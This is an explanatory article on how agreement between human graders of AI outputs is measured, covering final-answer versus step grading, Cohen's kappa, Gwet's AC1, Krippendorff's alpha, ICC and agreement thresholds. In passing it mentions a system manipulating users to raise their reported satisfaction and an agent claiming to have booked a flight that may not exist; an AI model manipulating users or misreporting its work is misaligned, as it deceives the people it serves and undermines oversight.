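# Agreement between human graders of AI outputs: final answers, intermediate steps and reliability thresholds

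## Grading an answer and grading the steps behind it

People grade the outputs of AI systems to evaluate the systems, to train them, and to check programs that grade automatically. A grader, also called a rater, annotator or judge, is a person who assigns a label or score to an AI output, such as "correct" for an answer or a score out of seven for a mathematical proof. Because any one grader may be careless or have odd standards, researchers usually have two or more people grade some of the same outputs separately, then count how often their labels match. They treat high agreement as the main evidence that the labels are trustworthy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to include some indication of how well their graders agreed.

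Two graders can agree that an answer is right and still disagree about whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so high agreement on answers doesn't imply high agreement on reasoning.

### What the grades are for

Grading is most visible in benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Some benchmarks need no human grader because their answers are integers, which a program can check. Proofs are harder to grade, and in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts score models' proofs from 0 to 7 on 60 problems, the hardest at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on economically valuable work, experts compare a model's work with a person's and record which they prefer, or a tie.

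Researchers also use human grades to train models. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to find the first major mistake, if any, in solutions written by a language model. The team used these labels to train a second model to predict whether the steps so far were correct. They trained it on the 1,560 graded solutions that remained after they removed about a fifth of the data because of unreliable graders and ambiguous problems.

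Developers also use human grades to check automatic judges, which are language models or programs that grade in place of a person. They want such judges because experts are slow and expensive. Luong and colleagues tested one that only had to decide whether a final answer was right, and it matched the human grader on 791 of 800 solutions. Agreement is much lower on open-ended work. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the human and automatic scores for an answer to a business case fell within ten percentage points of each other only 40% of the time. Pairs of human graders came that close only 46.7% of the time, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the task rather than the judge. Because human agreement is the standard in such comparisons, it is important to know what the graders were agreeing about.

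### One answer, four steps

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the largest possible area of a rectangle with perimeter 20. Writing x and y for the sides, the system answers:

1. x + y = 10.
2. By symmetry, the maximum is at x = y.
3. So x = y = 5.
4. The area is 25.

Graders A and B both accept the final answer, 25, which is correct. Grader A also accepts step 2, but grader B marks it as unjustified because symmetry alone does not show that the point is a maximum.

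Grader B has a point. Swapping x and y leaves the area unchanged, so the graph of the area against x is symmetric about x = 5. A smooth curve is flat where it crosses its line of symmetry, but that point may be a maximum or a minimum. The argument is missing one line: the area is x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)², which cannot exceed 25 and reaches it at x = 5. Grader A, who is not being careless either, might reply that any competent reader supplies that line without noticing.

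The number 25 is the final answer, the result the system delivers, regardless of how it got there. Each numbered line is a step, one unit of the reasoning or action that leads to the final answer. Whoever designs the grading decides where each step begins and ends. Merging steps 2 and 3, for example, would produce a three-step solution with the same gap in it. Uesato and colleagues split solutions at the line breaks. *ClawTrack* (2026), a study of AI agents, divides the agent's work into turns, and experts give each turn four separate scores.

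An AI agent acts as well as writes. For example, it can search, click and run code. A run is the full record of its actions and observations on one task, which other authors call a trajectory, trace or transcript. An agent's final answer needs to be defined carefully. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

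Outcome grading means judging only the final answer or end state, while process grading means judging the steps, one by one or as a whole. For both, graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points. Luong and colleagues' basic rubric for proofs gives 7 points for a solution that is fully correct, rigorous and complete, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 for anything else, though their experts could also give scores in between.

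A good process does not guarantee a good outcome either. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give every run a process score and an outcome label. The process score is the number of rubric points the agent earned divided by the number it could have earned, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome label is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page without a password can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The rectangle example is the reverse, with a good outcome and a disputed process.

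Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. This advice is sound for its main target, tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls. A rubric that awards points for sub-goals is less rigid because the agent can reach them in its own way. When a user asks for a proof, the steps are part of the requested output, so grading the output includes grading the steps.

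The simplest measure of agreement between graders is raw agreement, the share of items to which two graders, working independently, give the same label. It does not correct for chance matches, although other coefficients do. For the rectangle, raw agreement depends entirely on what counts as an item, even though the graders' opinions stay the same. They agree on the final answer, which is one case out of one. If each grader judges each step by itself, they agree on three steps out of four. If they judge whether the whole solution is sound, they disagree. Uesato and colleagues used another convention for their training labels, counting every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Under that convention, if grader B's complaint about step 2 is a major mistake, B's labels for steps 3 and 4 also become incorrect, and agreement drops to one step in four.

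### Agreeing, being right and measuring the right thing

Reliability is the extent to which graders agree with each other. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrated this with two thermometers. A mercury thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4 °C. If the manufacturer had printed the mercury thermometer's scale two degrees too high, its readings would be wrong, but it would still be more reliable.

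Graders can agree perfectly and still be inaccurate. In a variant of the rectangle problem, x and y are non-negative numbers that add up to 10, and the task is to find the largest possible value of x² + y². The system again argues that the maximum is at x = y = 5 by symmetry, and answers 50. Two graders who trust the symmetry argument accept every step and the answer, so their raw agreement is 100%. But the correct answer is 100, at x = 10 and y = 0, and 50 is the smallest value the expression can take. Adding a third grader who trusted the same argument would have made everyone more confident without correcting the error.

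In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Disagreement means that some graders are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the material, but graders who agree may simply share a prejudice. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that researchers in AI in education rely far too heavily on agreement. They cite work that compared graders with experts instead of with one another, and found that high agreement can hide superficial judgements when the graders have the same biases or don't know the subject well.

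Validity is whether a label measures what matters. An accurate label can still be irrelevant, so it helps to distinguish validity from accuracy, although some writers, including Artstein, use "validity" to mean correctness in general. "Final answer correct" is an accurate label for the rectangle, and it tells someone fencing off a garden all they need to know. But it is weak evidence that the system can construct a proof, since, as Luong and colleagues note, guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

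Agreement depends on the graders' instructions as much as on the graders themselves. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that makes the right solution unreachable unless the solver takes it back. Step 2 of the rectangle solution is true and leads to the right answer, so under that instruction grader B would probably have to let it pass, and the disagreement with grader A would vanish. Under a rubric that reserves full marks for a rigorous and complete solution, grader B's objection counts. A designer can therefore raise agreement by choosing the more lenient instruction, but the resulting label, though good for some purposes, will be useless for judging rigour.

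Something similar can happen between research teams. AgentRewardBench is a collection of 1,302 agent runs with expert labels, and its human graders agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues regraded 30 runs that those graders had marked as successful, using their own guidelines for what a user would accept, and rejected eight. Some of the eight may have been grading errors, but the two teams could also have disagreed because they defined success differently, and a reader can't tell which from the 89.3% agreement rate.

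Agreement between graders cannot show whether their grades are valid. One way to test validity is to compare the grades with a separate measure. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in which trainee tutors answered both open and multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Human graders' scores for the open answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores from one of the language models that graded the same answers correlated at 0.48. These correlations are modest and come from a short test, so they give only some support to the claim that the grades track a real skill.

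### Final-answer error and trace error

AI researchers have reported the two kinds of grade separately since at least the work of Uesato and colleagues, who note that Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun had already contrasted process and outcome in a blog post. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. Final-answer error is the share of problems for which a system fails to give the correct final answer, and a program can measure it by comparing two strings of characters. Trace error is the share, among solutions with a correct final answer, that contain at least one incorrect step. Measuring trace error required people, and two graders read the solution to each of 200 correctly answered problems per system.

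Trace error covers only solutions with correct final answers, because anyone with an answer key can filter out the wrong ones. That filter doesn't catch a bad argument for the right answer, and a student might learn from it in a classroom. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then explained that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer, 12.

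Anyone who measured only final-answer error would have missed the main difference between two of the systems, which was in their trace error. The first, which learned only from whether its final answers were correct, had a final-answer error of 23.5% and a trace error of 19.8%. The second, which learned to imitate full written solutions, had a final-answer error of 22.3% and a trace error of 11.4%.

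Those trace errors are averages over graders who sometimes disagreed. For the system trained on final answers, both graders found an error in 7.9% of the solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the solutions. The corresponding figures for the imitating system were 4.8% and 18.0%. Its error rate is lower on both measures, so the comparison between the systems is fairly safe, but the size of either system's trace error depends heavily on whose judgement one accepts.

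Grading only the final answer is probably less of a problem in school mathematics than in other work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, but in other work a bad step can make the result look better. For example, users may report more satisfaction when a system manipulates them.

Researchers now use both kinds of grading well beyond school problems. Rosset and colleagues use them for web agents, and *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) uses them for research-level mathematics, where a program checks final answers and mathematicians grade the proofs. The strongest model in the benchmark's current version, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on final answers and gave complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the problems, though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions.

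## How agreement is calculated

Raw agreement alone can mislead because two graders will match on some items even if neither looks at the work. Two graders who toss a coin to choose between "right" and "wrong" will match about half the time, and two who accept nearly every step without reading it will match nearly always. Chance-corrected coefficients adjust for the matches expected by chance, but statisticians disagree about how to estimate that number. The choice of method matters most when one label is rare, as "error" often is among the steps of a solution.

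### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed the most widely used coefficient, kappa (κ), in 1960. It applies when two graders each give every item one label. Suppose that graders A and B judge 100 final answers and disagree on ten, five in each direction:

| | B: right | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: right** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **A: wrong** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The observed agreement, pₒ, is (45 + 45)/100 = 0.90. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the graders would match if each used the labels at the same rates as before but chose independently of the other. Each says "right" half the time, so both would say "right" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and "wrong" on another 0.25, which gives pₑ = 0.50. With two labels, if A gives one of them to a share a of the items and B gives it to a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With more labels, pₑ is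 the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two graders' shares.

Chance accounts for 50 matches, which leaves room for 50 more, and the graders achieved 40 of them. Kappa is that fraction:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected from independent labelling, and negative when they agree less often than that.

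Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, follows from a particular model of how the graders would have labelled the items without the agreement of interest. Nobody observes pₑ, and a different model gives a different coefficient.

### The same 90% agreement on steps

Now suppose that the same two graders judge 1,000 individual steps. Both mark an error on 50 steps, each marks another 50 that the other accepts, and both accept 850:

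| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **A: no error** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is again 90%, but each grader marks only 10% of the steps, so the agreement expected from independent labelling is pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. In 1,000 steps, that is 820 matches. The graders matched on 900, which is 80 of the 180 possible matches above chance, so κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

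The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative to kappa. It uses the same formula but calculates pₑ differently. With two labels, pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged across the graders. Here q = 0.1, so pₑ = 0.18 and AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For the final answers, q = 0.5 and AC1 equals kappa.

Another measure leaves out the steps both graders accepted and covers only agreement on the error label. It is 2 × (items both mark)/(A's marks + B's marks), which machine-learning researchers call the F1 score. Each grader marked 100 steps as errors, and they both marked 50 of the same steps, so agreement is 2 × 50/(100 + 100) = 50%.

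| Measure | 100 final answers | 1,000 steps | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | Share of all items on which the labels match |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.44 | Share of the possible improvement over independent labelling |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Agreement beyond a baseline that shrinks as one label becomes rare |
| Agreement on "wrong" or "error" | 90% | 50% | Chance that one grader's mark has a match from the other |

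The 90% figure shows how often both graders gave a step the same label. The 50% figure is more relevant to training a model to find errors, because each grader applied the error label to only half of the steps that the other labeled as errors.

### The dispute over rare labels

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example. Two raters sort 125 people into "+" and "−". They agree on "+" for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so raw agreement is 94.4%. Yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet thinks this is plainly the wrong result for two raters who agree so often. One could reply that whenever one rater gave a person a "−", the other rater disagreed.

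In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but κ was 0.00. κ is zero whenever only one rater gives every item the same score, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. For another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models and κ is again reported as 0.00, although if all the scores were identical, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

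Gwet's best argument is that kappa can vary widely even when graders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose each grader correctly judges 95% of sound steps and 95% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of steps, however common wrong steps are. But by Gwet's formulas, kappa is 0.81 if half the steps are wrong, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. Gwet concludes that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when a label is very rare or very common.

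AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that a match is due to luck only if at least one grader was guessing. With two labels, a guesser picks each with probability ½ and so matches the other grader half the time. Guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates how common guessing was from the label frequencies. Random guessing moves the labels towards an even split, so the estimate is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of all labels that are one of the two. This is 1 when the split is even and close to 0 when one label dominates. Because guesses match half the time, pₑ is half of this estimate, or 2q(1 − q). For K labels, pₑ = Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)/(K − 1), where qₖ is the share of all labels that are label k. AC1 suits unordered labels from two or more graders.

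Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2q(1 − q) is exactly how often two independent graders with the same label frequencies would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. It rises as a label becomes rarer, which is when matches are easiest to get. The step example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each grader still marks 100 of the 1,000 steps, but that the overlap between their marks changes:

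| Steps both graders mark | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 | Agreement on "error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 10, as chance predicts | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0% |

If two graders each mark 10% of steps but never the same step, their AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke give the same example with the proportions reversed, so that each rater uses the label on 90% of items. They also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a "true" agreement defined within the same guessing model that AC1 is based on.

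Kappa's defenders think it should be sensitive to rare labels. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a reply to Gwet in which Kraemer and colleagues say it is well known that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. On this view, kappa measures how well graders tell items apart, which is difficult when the items are nearly all alike. Gwet's equally skilled graders are an example. If 100 of 10,000 steps are wrong, a grader who is 95% accurate catches 95 of the errors but also marks 495 sound steps as wrong, so about five in six of the grader's marks are false alarms. A kappa of 0.14 is therefore a reasonable measure of the labels' reliability, though it understates the grader's skill.

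For grading steps, kappa's defenders have the better case. The usual purpose is to find errors, and a careless grader is more likely to accept a step than to guess at random, so Gwet's model of guessing fits poorly. But kappa becomes unstable when a sample contains only a handful of errors. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two annotators grade the extraction of reasoning from legal judgments, notes that when most ratings fall in one category, small changes can swing kappa widely, even below zero. A low kappa from such a sample may mean that the graders are poor or only that there were few errors to find.

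The choice of coefficient can also make the same data look better. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Vach and Gerke warn against describing AC1 with words such as "substantial", which other statisticians attached to ranges of kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, then reporting it with the raw agreement, the label frequencies and at least one alternative. With two graders and two labels, it is simpler to publish the counts for the four possible pairs of labels, since readers can calculate every coefficient from them.

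### Labelling errors in agents' runs

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for measuring how AI agents work, reports a real case of high raw agreement and modest kappa. Two people separately labelled agents' runs with 17 types of error, such as repeating an action without making progress or misreading a tool's output. A run could have several of these errors. The comparison covered 42 failed runs, so each person made 42 × 17 = 714 yes-or-no decisions.

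Two people labelling errors in failed runs agreed on 86.8% of the decisions. Both said yes on 57 decisions, only one did on 94, and neither did on 563. Agreement on the "yes" label was 55%. Had they labelled independently at the same rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time, so κ was only 0.47. AC1 would be about 0.82.

Even a kappa of 0.47 may overstate agreement, because Zhou and colleagues pooled the decisions for all 17 error types, and some types are far more common than others. A language model labelled their larger sample of 2,857 failed attempts and found a reasoning error in 83% of them. Suppose two people marked "reasoning error" on every attempt and nothing else. Their pooled kappa would be 1, even though their labels would not distinguish one attempt from another. Looking at each error type separately would reveal this.

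The pooled figures were also the standard for judging that model. Its agreement with the two people averaged 88.0% (κ = 0.54), about the same as their agreement with each other, though it agreed more with one (91.5%) than with the other (84.5%). An automatic judge can therefore reach the human level of agreement on this task and still disagree with a person about many of the errors.

### More graders and missing labels

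Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any fixed number of labels per item. Each item's score is the share of grader pairs who chose the same label. If two of three graders mark a step as an error, one of the three pairs matches, so the step scores ⅓. If r graders label an item and rₖ of them choose label k, the item's score is Σ rₖ(rₖ − 1)/(r(r − 1)). The average score over all items is pₒ. The expected agreement is pₑ = Σ qₖ², where qₖ is again the share of all labels that are label k, and the final formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa suits unordered labels, and different items can have different graders.

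Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalizes Scott's pi. Both pool the graders' labels to calculate chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps each grader's label frequencies separate. Oddly, this means that at the same raw agreement, Cohen's kappa is lower for graders who use each label at the same rate than for graders whose rates differ. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves this in general. Suppose that in the step example grader A marks 150 errors and grader B marks 50, all of which A also marked. Raw agreement is still 90%, but Cohen's kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.46, although A now marks three times as many errors as B. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.44.

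Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different graders gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole data set. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. In the step example, Dₒ = 0.10 and Dₑ ≈ 0.18, so α = 0.44. Alpha includes a small correction because the random draw cannot pick the same label twice, but with 2,000 labels it is too small to change the rounded result.

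Alpha is more flexible than the kappas. It allows missing labels, because an item needs only two labels to contribute. This helps when many graders share a large collection and each sees only part of it. Alpha also works with any sensible measure of distance between labels, such as the squared difference between two scores. It is still subject to the prevalence effect, because a rare label makes Dₑ small just as it makes kappa's pₑ large.

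### Graded scores

On the scale of 0 to 7 that Luong and colleagues used for proofs, two experts who give 6 and 7 nearly agree, while two who give 0 and 7 could hardly disagree more. Raw agreement and ordinary kappa count both pairs simply as mismatches. Weighted kappa, which suits two graders and ordered scores, gives each pair of scores a penalty that grows with the gap between them:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty)/(average penalty if the graders scored independently)

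The penalty for a disagreement is usually the gap between the two grades or the square of that gap. *PrivDev* (2026) expresses the squared version as partial credit, 1 − (gap/range)². On the proof scale, grades of 6 and 7 get 98% credit, 1 and 6 get 49%, and 0 and 7 get none. Gwet's AC2 applies the same kind of weights to AC1. *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, a simulation study by Cicchetti and Fleiss, found that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 items, depending on the number of points on the scale. An earlier estimate was 200.

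The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* disagreed most about how easily people could get and run the models, but always by a single level, and the squared-weight kappa was 0.912. Squared weights count one-level disagreements much less than larger ones, which is reasonable if neighbouring levels mean nearly the same thing. On the proof scale, however, a 6 means a proof with minor errors and a 7 means a complete one, so two experts could have a high weighted kappa while regularly disagreeing about whether proofs were complete.

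The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores when the same graders score every item. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the grader, and leftover error. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use two versions for n items and k graders:

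ICC(A,1) = (I − E)/(I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

ICC(A,k) = (I − E)/(I + (R − E)/n)

An analysis of variance produces I, R and E, the mean squares for items, graders and error. ICC(A,1) is the reliability of one grader's score, and ICC(A,k) is the reliability of the average of all k graders' scores.

Suppose one expert gives five proofs 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and another always gives one point less. Their scores have a correlation of 1, but ICC(A,1) is 0.93 because the graders do not give the same scores. If the first expert instead gives 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, and the second again gives one point less, ICC(A,1) drops to 0.50. The experts still disagree by exactly one point on each proof, but ICC(A,1) is lower because the proofs differ less from one another. This is another form of the prevalence effect.

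Li and colleagues tested whether the scale changes agreement. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six datasets three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed.

| Scale | ICC among the 12 people | ICC between the people's average and the models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

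The reliability figures for the people appear to describe the average of all twelve people's scores. By the standard conversion, a single person's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. These single-person figures are more relevant to a project with only one grader per item.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the scale deliberately and find 0–5 the best on average. Their study is good evidence for keeping the scale fixed when comparing agreement figures, but weaker evidence for preferring 0–5. There is no obvious reason for the middle scale to be the worst, and the human part of the drop in agreement came mainly from the six men, whose ICC was 0.904, 0.836 and 0.898 on the three scales, compared with 0.933, 0.932 and 0.920 for the six women. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, people and models agreed best on the 0–10 scale. Because graders could give fractions, the experiment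 also provides little evidence about scales on which they must choose one of a few whole numbers.

The results also show how variation between items affects the ICC. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between people and models was 8.5% of the scale for MT-Bench and 10.2% for STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that graders score for similarity. Yet the ICC was lower for MT-Bench, at 0.52 against 0.91 for STS-B, likely because sentence pairs range from unrelated to nearly identical, while most chatbot answers are of fairly similar quality. Reporting the average gap alongside the ICC lets readers see this difference.

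### Near misses in location

Two graders may agree that a solution contains an error but place it at different steps. The strictest measure of their agreement is exact match, the share of solutions for which both name the same step. A solution where they name steps 4 and 5 counts as a mismatch, just like one where they name steps 4 and 40.

A looser measure is match within k steps, which counts two locations as agreeing if they are no more than k steps apart. It suits cases where the boundary between steps is arbitrary, or where one grader marks the line that introduces a false assumption and the other marks the next line, which uses it. But it also counts graders as agreeing when they found unrelated mistakes in neighbouring steps, and these cases can be told apart only by reading the graders' written reasons.

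Tolerance makes lucky matches more common, especially in short solutions. If two graders each picked one of n steps at random, the probability that their choices were within k steps of each other would be

pₑ = ((2k + 1)n − k(k + 1))/n²

Two graders who each pick a step at random will land within one step of each other 62.5% of the time in a four-step solution, 24% in a twelve-step solution and 7% in a forty-step solution. If graders match within one step on 60% of solutions, that is slightly worse than chance for four-step solutions, but gives a kappa of about 0.48 for twelve-step solutions. Real graders do not pick evenly, because errors may cluster in the middle or at the end. A better baseline pairs the step one grader marked in one solution with the step the other grader marked in a different solution of the same length, and counts how often those match. A study that uses a tolerance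 should therefore report its size, the lengths of the solutions and the exact-match rate.

If graders can mark several steps, each produces a set. Suppose that in a twelve-step solution A marks steps 3, 4 and 7, and B marks 4, 7, 9 and 10. The sets are not identical, so exact match is 0. Other measures give partial credit:

- **Hamming agreement** is the share of all steps that get the same treatment from both graders. They differ on steps 3, 9 and 10, so it is 9/12 = 75%.
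- **Jaccard overlap** is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 2/5 = 40%.
- **F1** is twice the number in both sets divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, or 4/7 = 57%.
- **MASI** multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, ⅔ if one contains the other, ⅓ if they overlap in any other way, and 0 if they share nothing. It is 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.13.

The main choice is whether to count steps that neither grader marked. If the solution had 100 steps and the graders marked the same ones as before, Hamming agreement would rise to 97%, but the other three figures would not change. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the problem with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal they see, but they all agree that there is no elephant, so adding animals to a list of possible animals raises Hamming agreement. But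 an engineer who inspects an aircraft and leaves most boxes on a list of defects unticked is confirming that those defects are absent, which is an important part of the job.

The same measures apply to sets of error types. Zhou and colleagues' 86.8% is Hamming agreement over 17 types. Adding ten types that neither grader used would have raised it to 91.7% and the pooled kappa from 0.47 to 0.50. Menzner and Leidner's coefficient avoids this by calculating expected agreement separately for each label, so unused labels have no effect. Researchers can also use Jaccard or MASI distance, which is 1 minus the overlap, in Krippendorff's alpha. This corrects for chance and gives partial credit when graders find some of the same errors.

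## Agreement thresholds and what they can show

Researchers usually judge an agreement coefficient by comparing it with a customary threshold, most often 0.8. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of language models as judges, describes 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. This threshold was first recommended for a different statistic, to people who used their labels differently. Some of the other thresholds have no supporting argument.

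### Where the thresholds come from

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) is the source of the labels most often attached to kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial". Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no argument for them. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans. Kappa was 0.21 and 0.30 respectively, which is "fair" on the scale, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

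The threshold of 0.8 is better justified. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, discussed it in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, a field whose researchers label texts by hand and then look for correlations between variables. Reidsma and Carletta report in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. By convention, researchers draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. Under the same convention, the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, but people often omit this condition.

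Carletta introduced the threshold to language technology in 1996 with *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, which urged computational linguists to adopt the methods of content analysis. The paper used kappa, and Reidsma and Carletta later acknowledged that it had implicitly assumed kappa and alpha were similar enough to share a rule of thumb. Computational linguists also use labels for a different purpose than content analysts do, mostly to train and test classifiers, and Reidsma and Carletta consider the 0.8 rule irrelevant for that.

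In *Interrater reliability*, McHugh (2012) argued that the familiar labels for kappa, which the article attributes to Cohen, were too lenient for health research because "substantial" agreement could describe data full of errors. McHugh proposed a stricter scale based on an analogy with correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that another explains, so McHugh squared kappa to estimate the share of the data that is reliable.

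*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests four bands for interpreting the intraclass correlation (ICC), but warns that "there are no standard values" for acceptable reliability. The bands assume at least 30 varied items and three graders. The band also depends on which version of the ICC a researcher reports. In Li and colleagues' experiment on grading scales, the twelve people had an "excellent" ICC of 0.957 as a group on the 0–5 scale, but only a "moderate" ICC of about 0.65 as individuals.

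| Source | Measure | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | κ | Below 0 poor, to 0.20 slight, to 0.40 fair, to 0.60 moderate, to 0.80 substantial, then almost perfect | Stipulated for one example |
| Krippendorff | α | 0.800 to rely on data, 0.667 for tentative conclusions | Experience with correlations in content analysis, plus convention |
| McHugh | κ | Below 0.60 inadequate, 0.60–0.79 moderate, 0.80–0.90 strong, then almost perfect | Argued from the square of κ |
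| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor, to 0.75 moderate, to 0.9 good, then excellent | Suggested as a rule of thumb |

In a handbook chapter published by AgreeStat, Gwet expects standards for agreement to vary between fields and notes that they have generally come from accumulated experience within each field. A threshold borrowed from neurology is not based on experience with grading mathematical proofs.

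### What kappa implies about accuracy

A threshold is easier to judge after converting it into a rate of mistakes. Suppose two graders give yes/no labels to items of which half are truly "yes". Each grader is right with probability a, whichever label is correct, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so pₒ = a² + (1 − a)². Each says "yes" half the time, so pₑ = ½. Putting these into the formula for kappa gives

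κ = (2a − 1)², and therefore a = (1 + √κ)/2

Adding a third grader of the same accuracy, a, and taking the majority label raises accuracy to a³ + 3a²(1 − a), the probability that at least two of the three are right.

| κ between two graders | Accuracy of one grader | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.667 | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.60 | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 0.40 | 81.6% | 91.1% |

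On these assumptions, majority labels from three graders with a pairwise κ of 0.60 are better than labels from one grader in a pair with a κ of 0.80. A project that uses majority labels can therefore accept a lower κ between individual graders than a project with one grader per item.

The conversion also shows a problem with McHugh's scale. McHugh squares κ to get the share of the data that is reliable, but κ is already the square of 2a − 1, the correlation between one grader's labels and the truth. At κ = 0.60, McHugh counts 36% of the data as reliable, whereas the conversion gives 89% of each grader's labels as correct. Part of this gap is due to different definitions, since a grader who guesses gets half of the labels right. McHugh also takes 80% raw agreement to mean that 20% of the data are wrong. But when two graders disagree about a yes/no item, one of them is right, and on the same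 assumptions only 11% of each grader's labels would be wrong.

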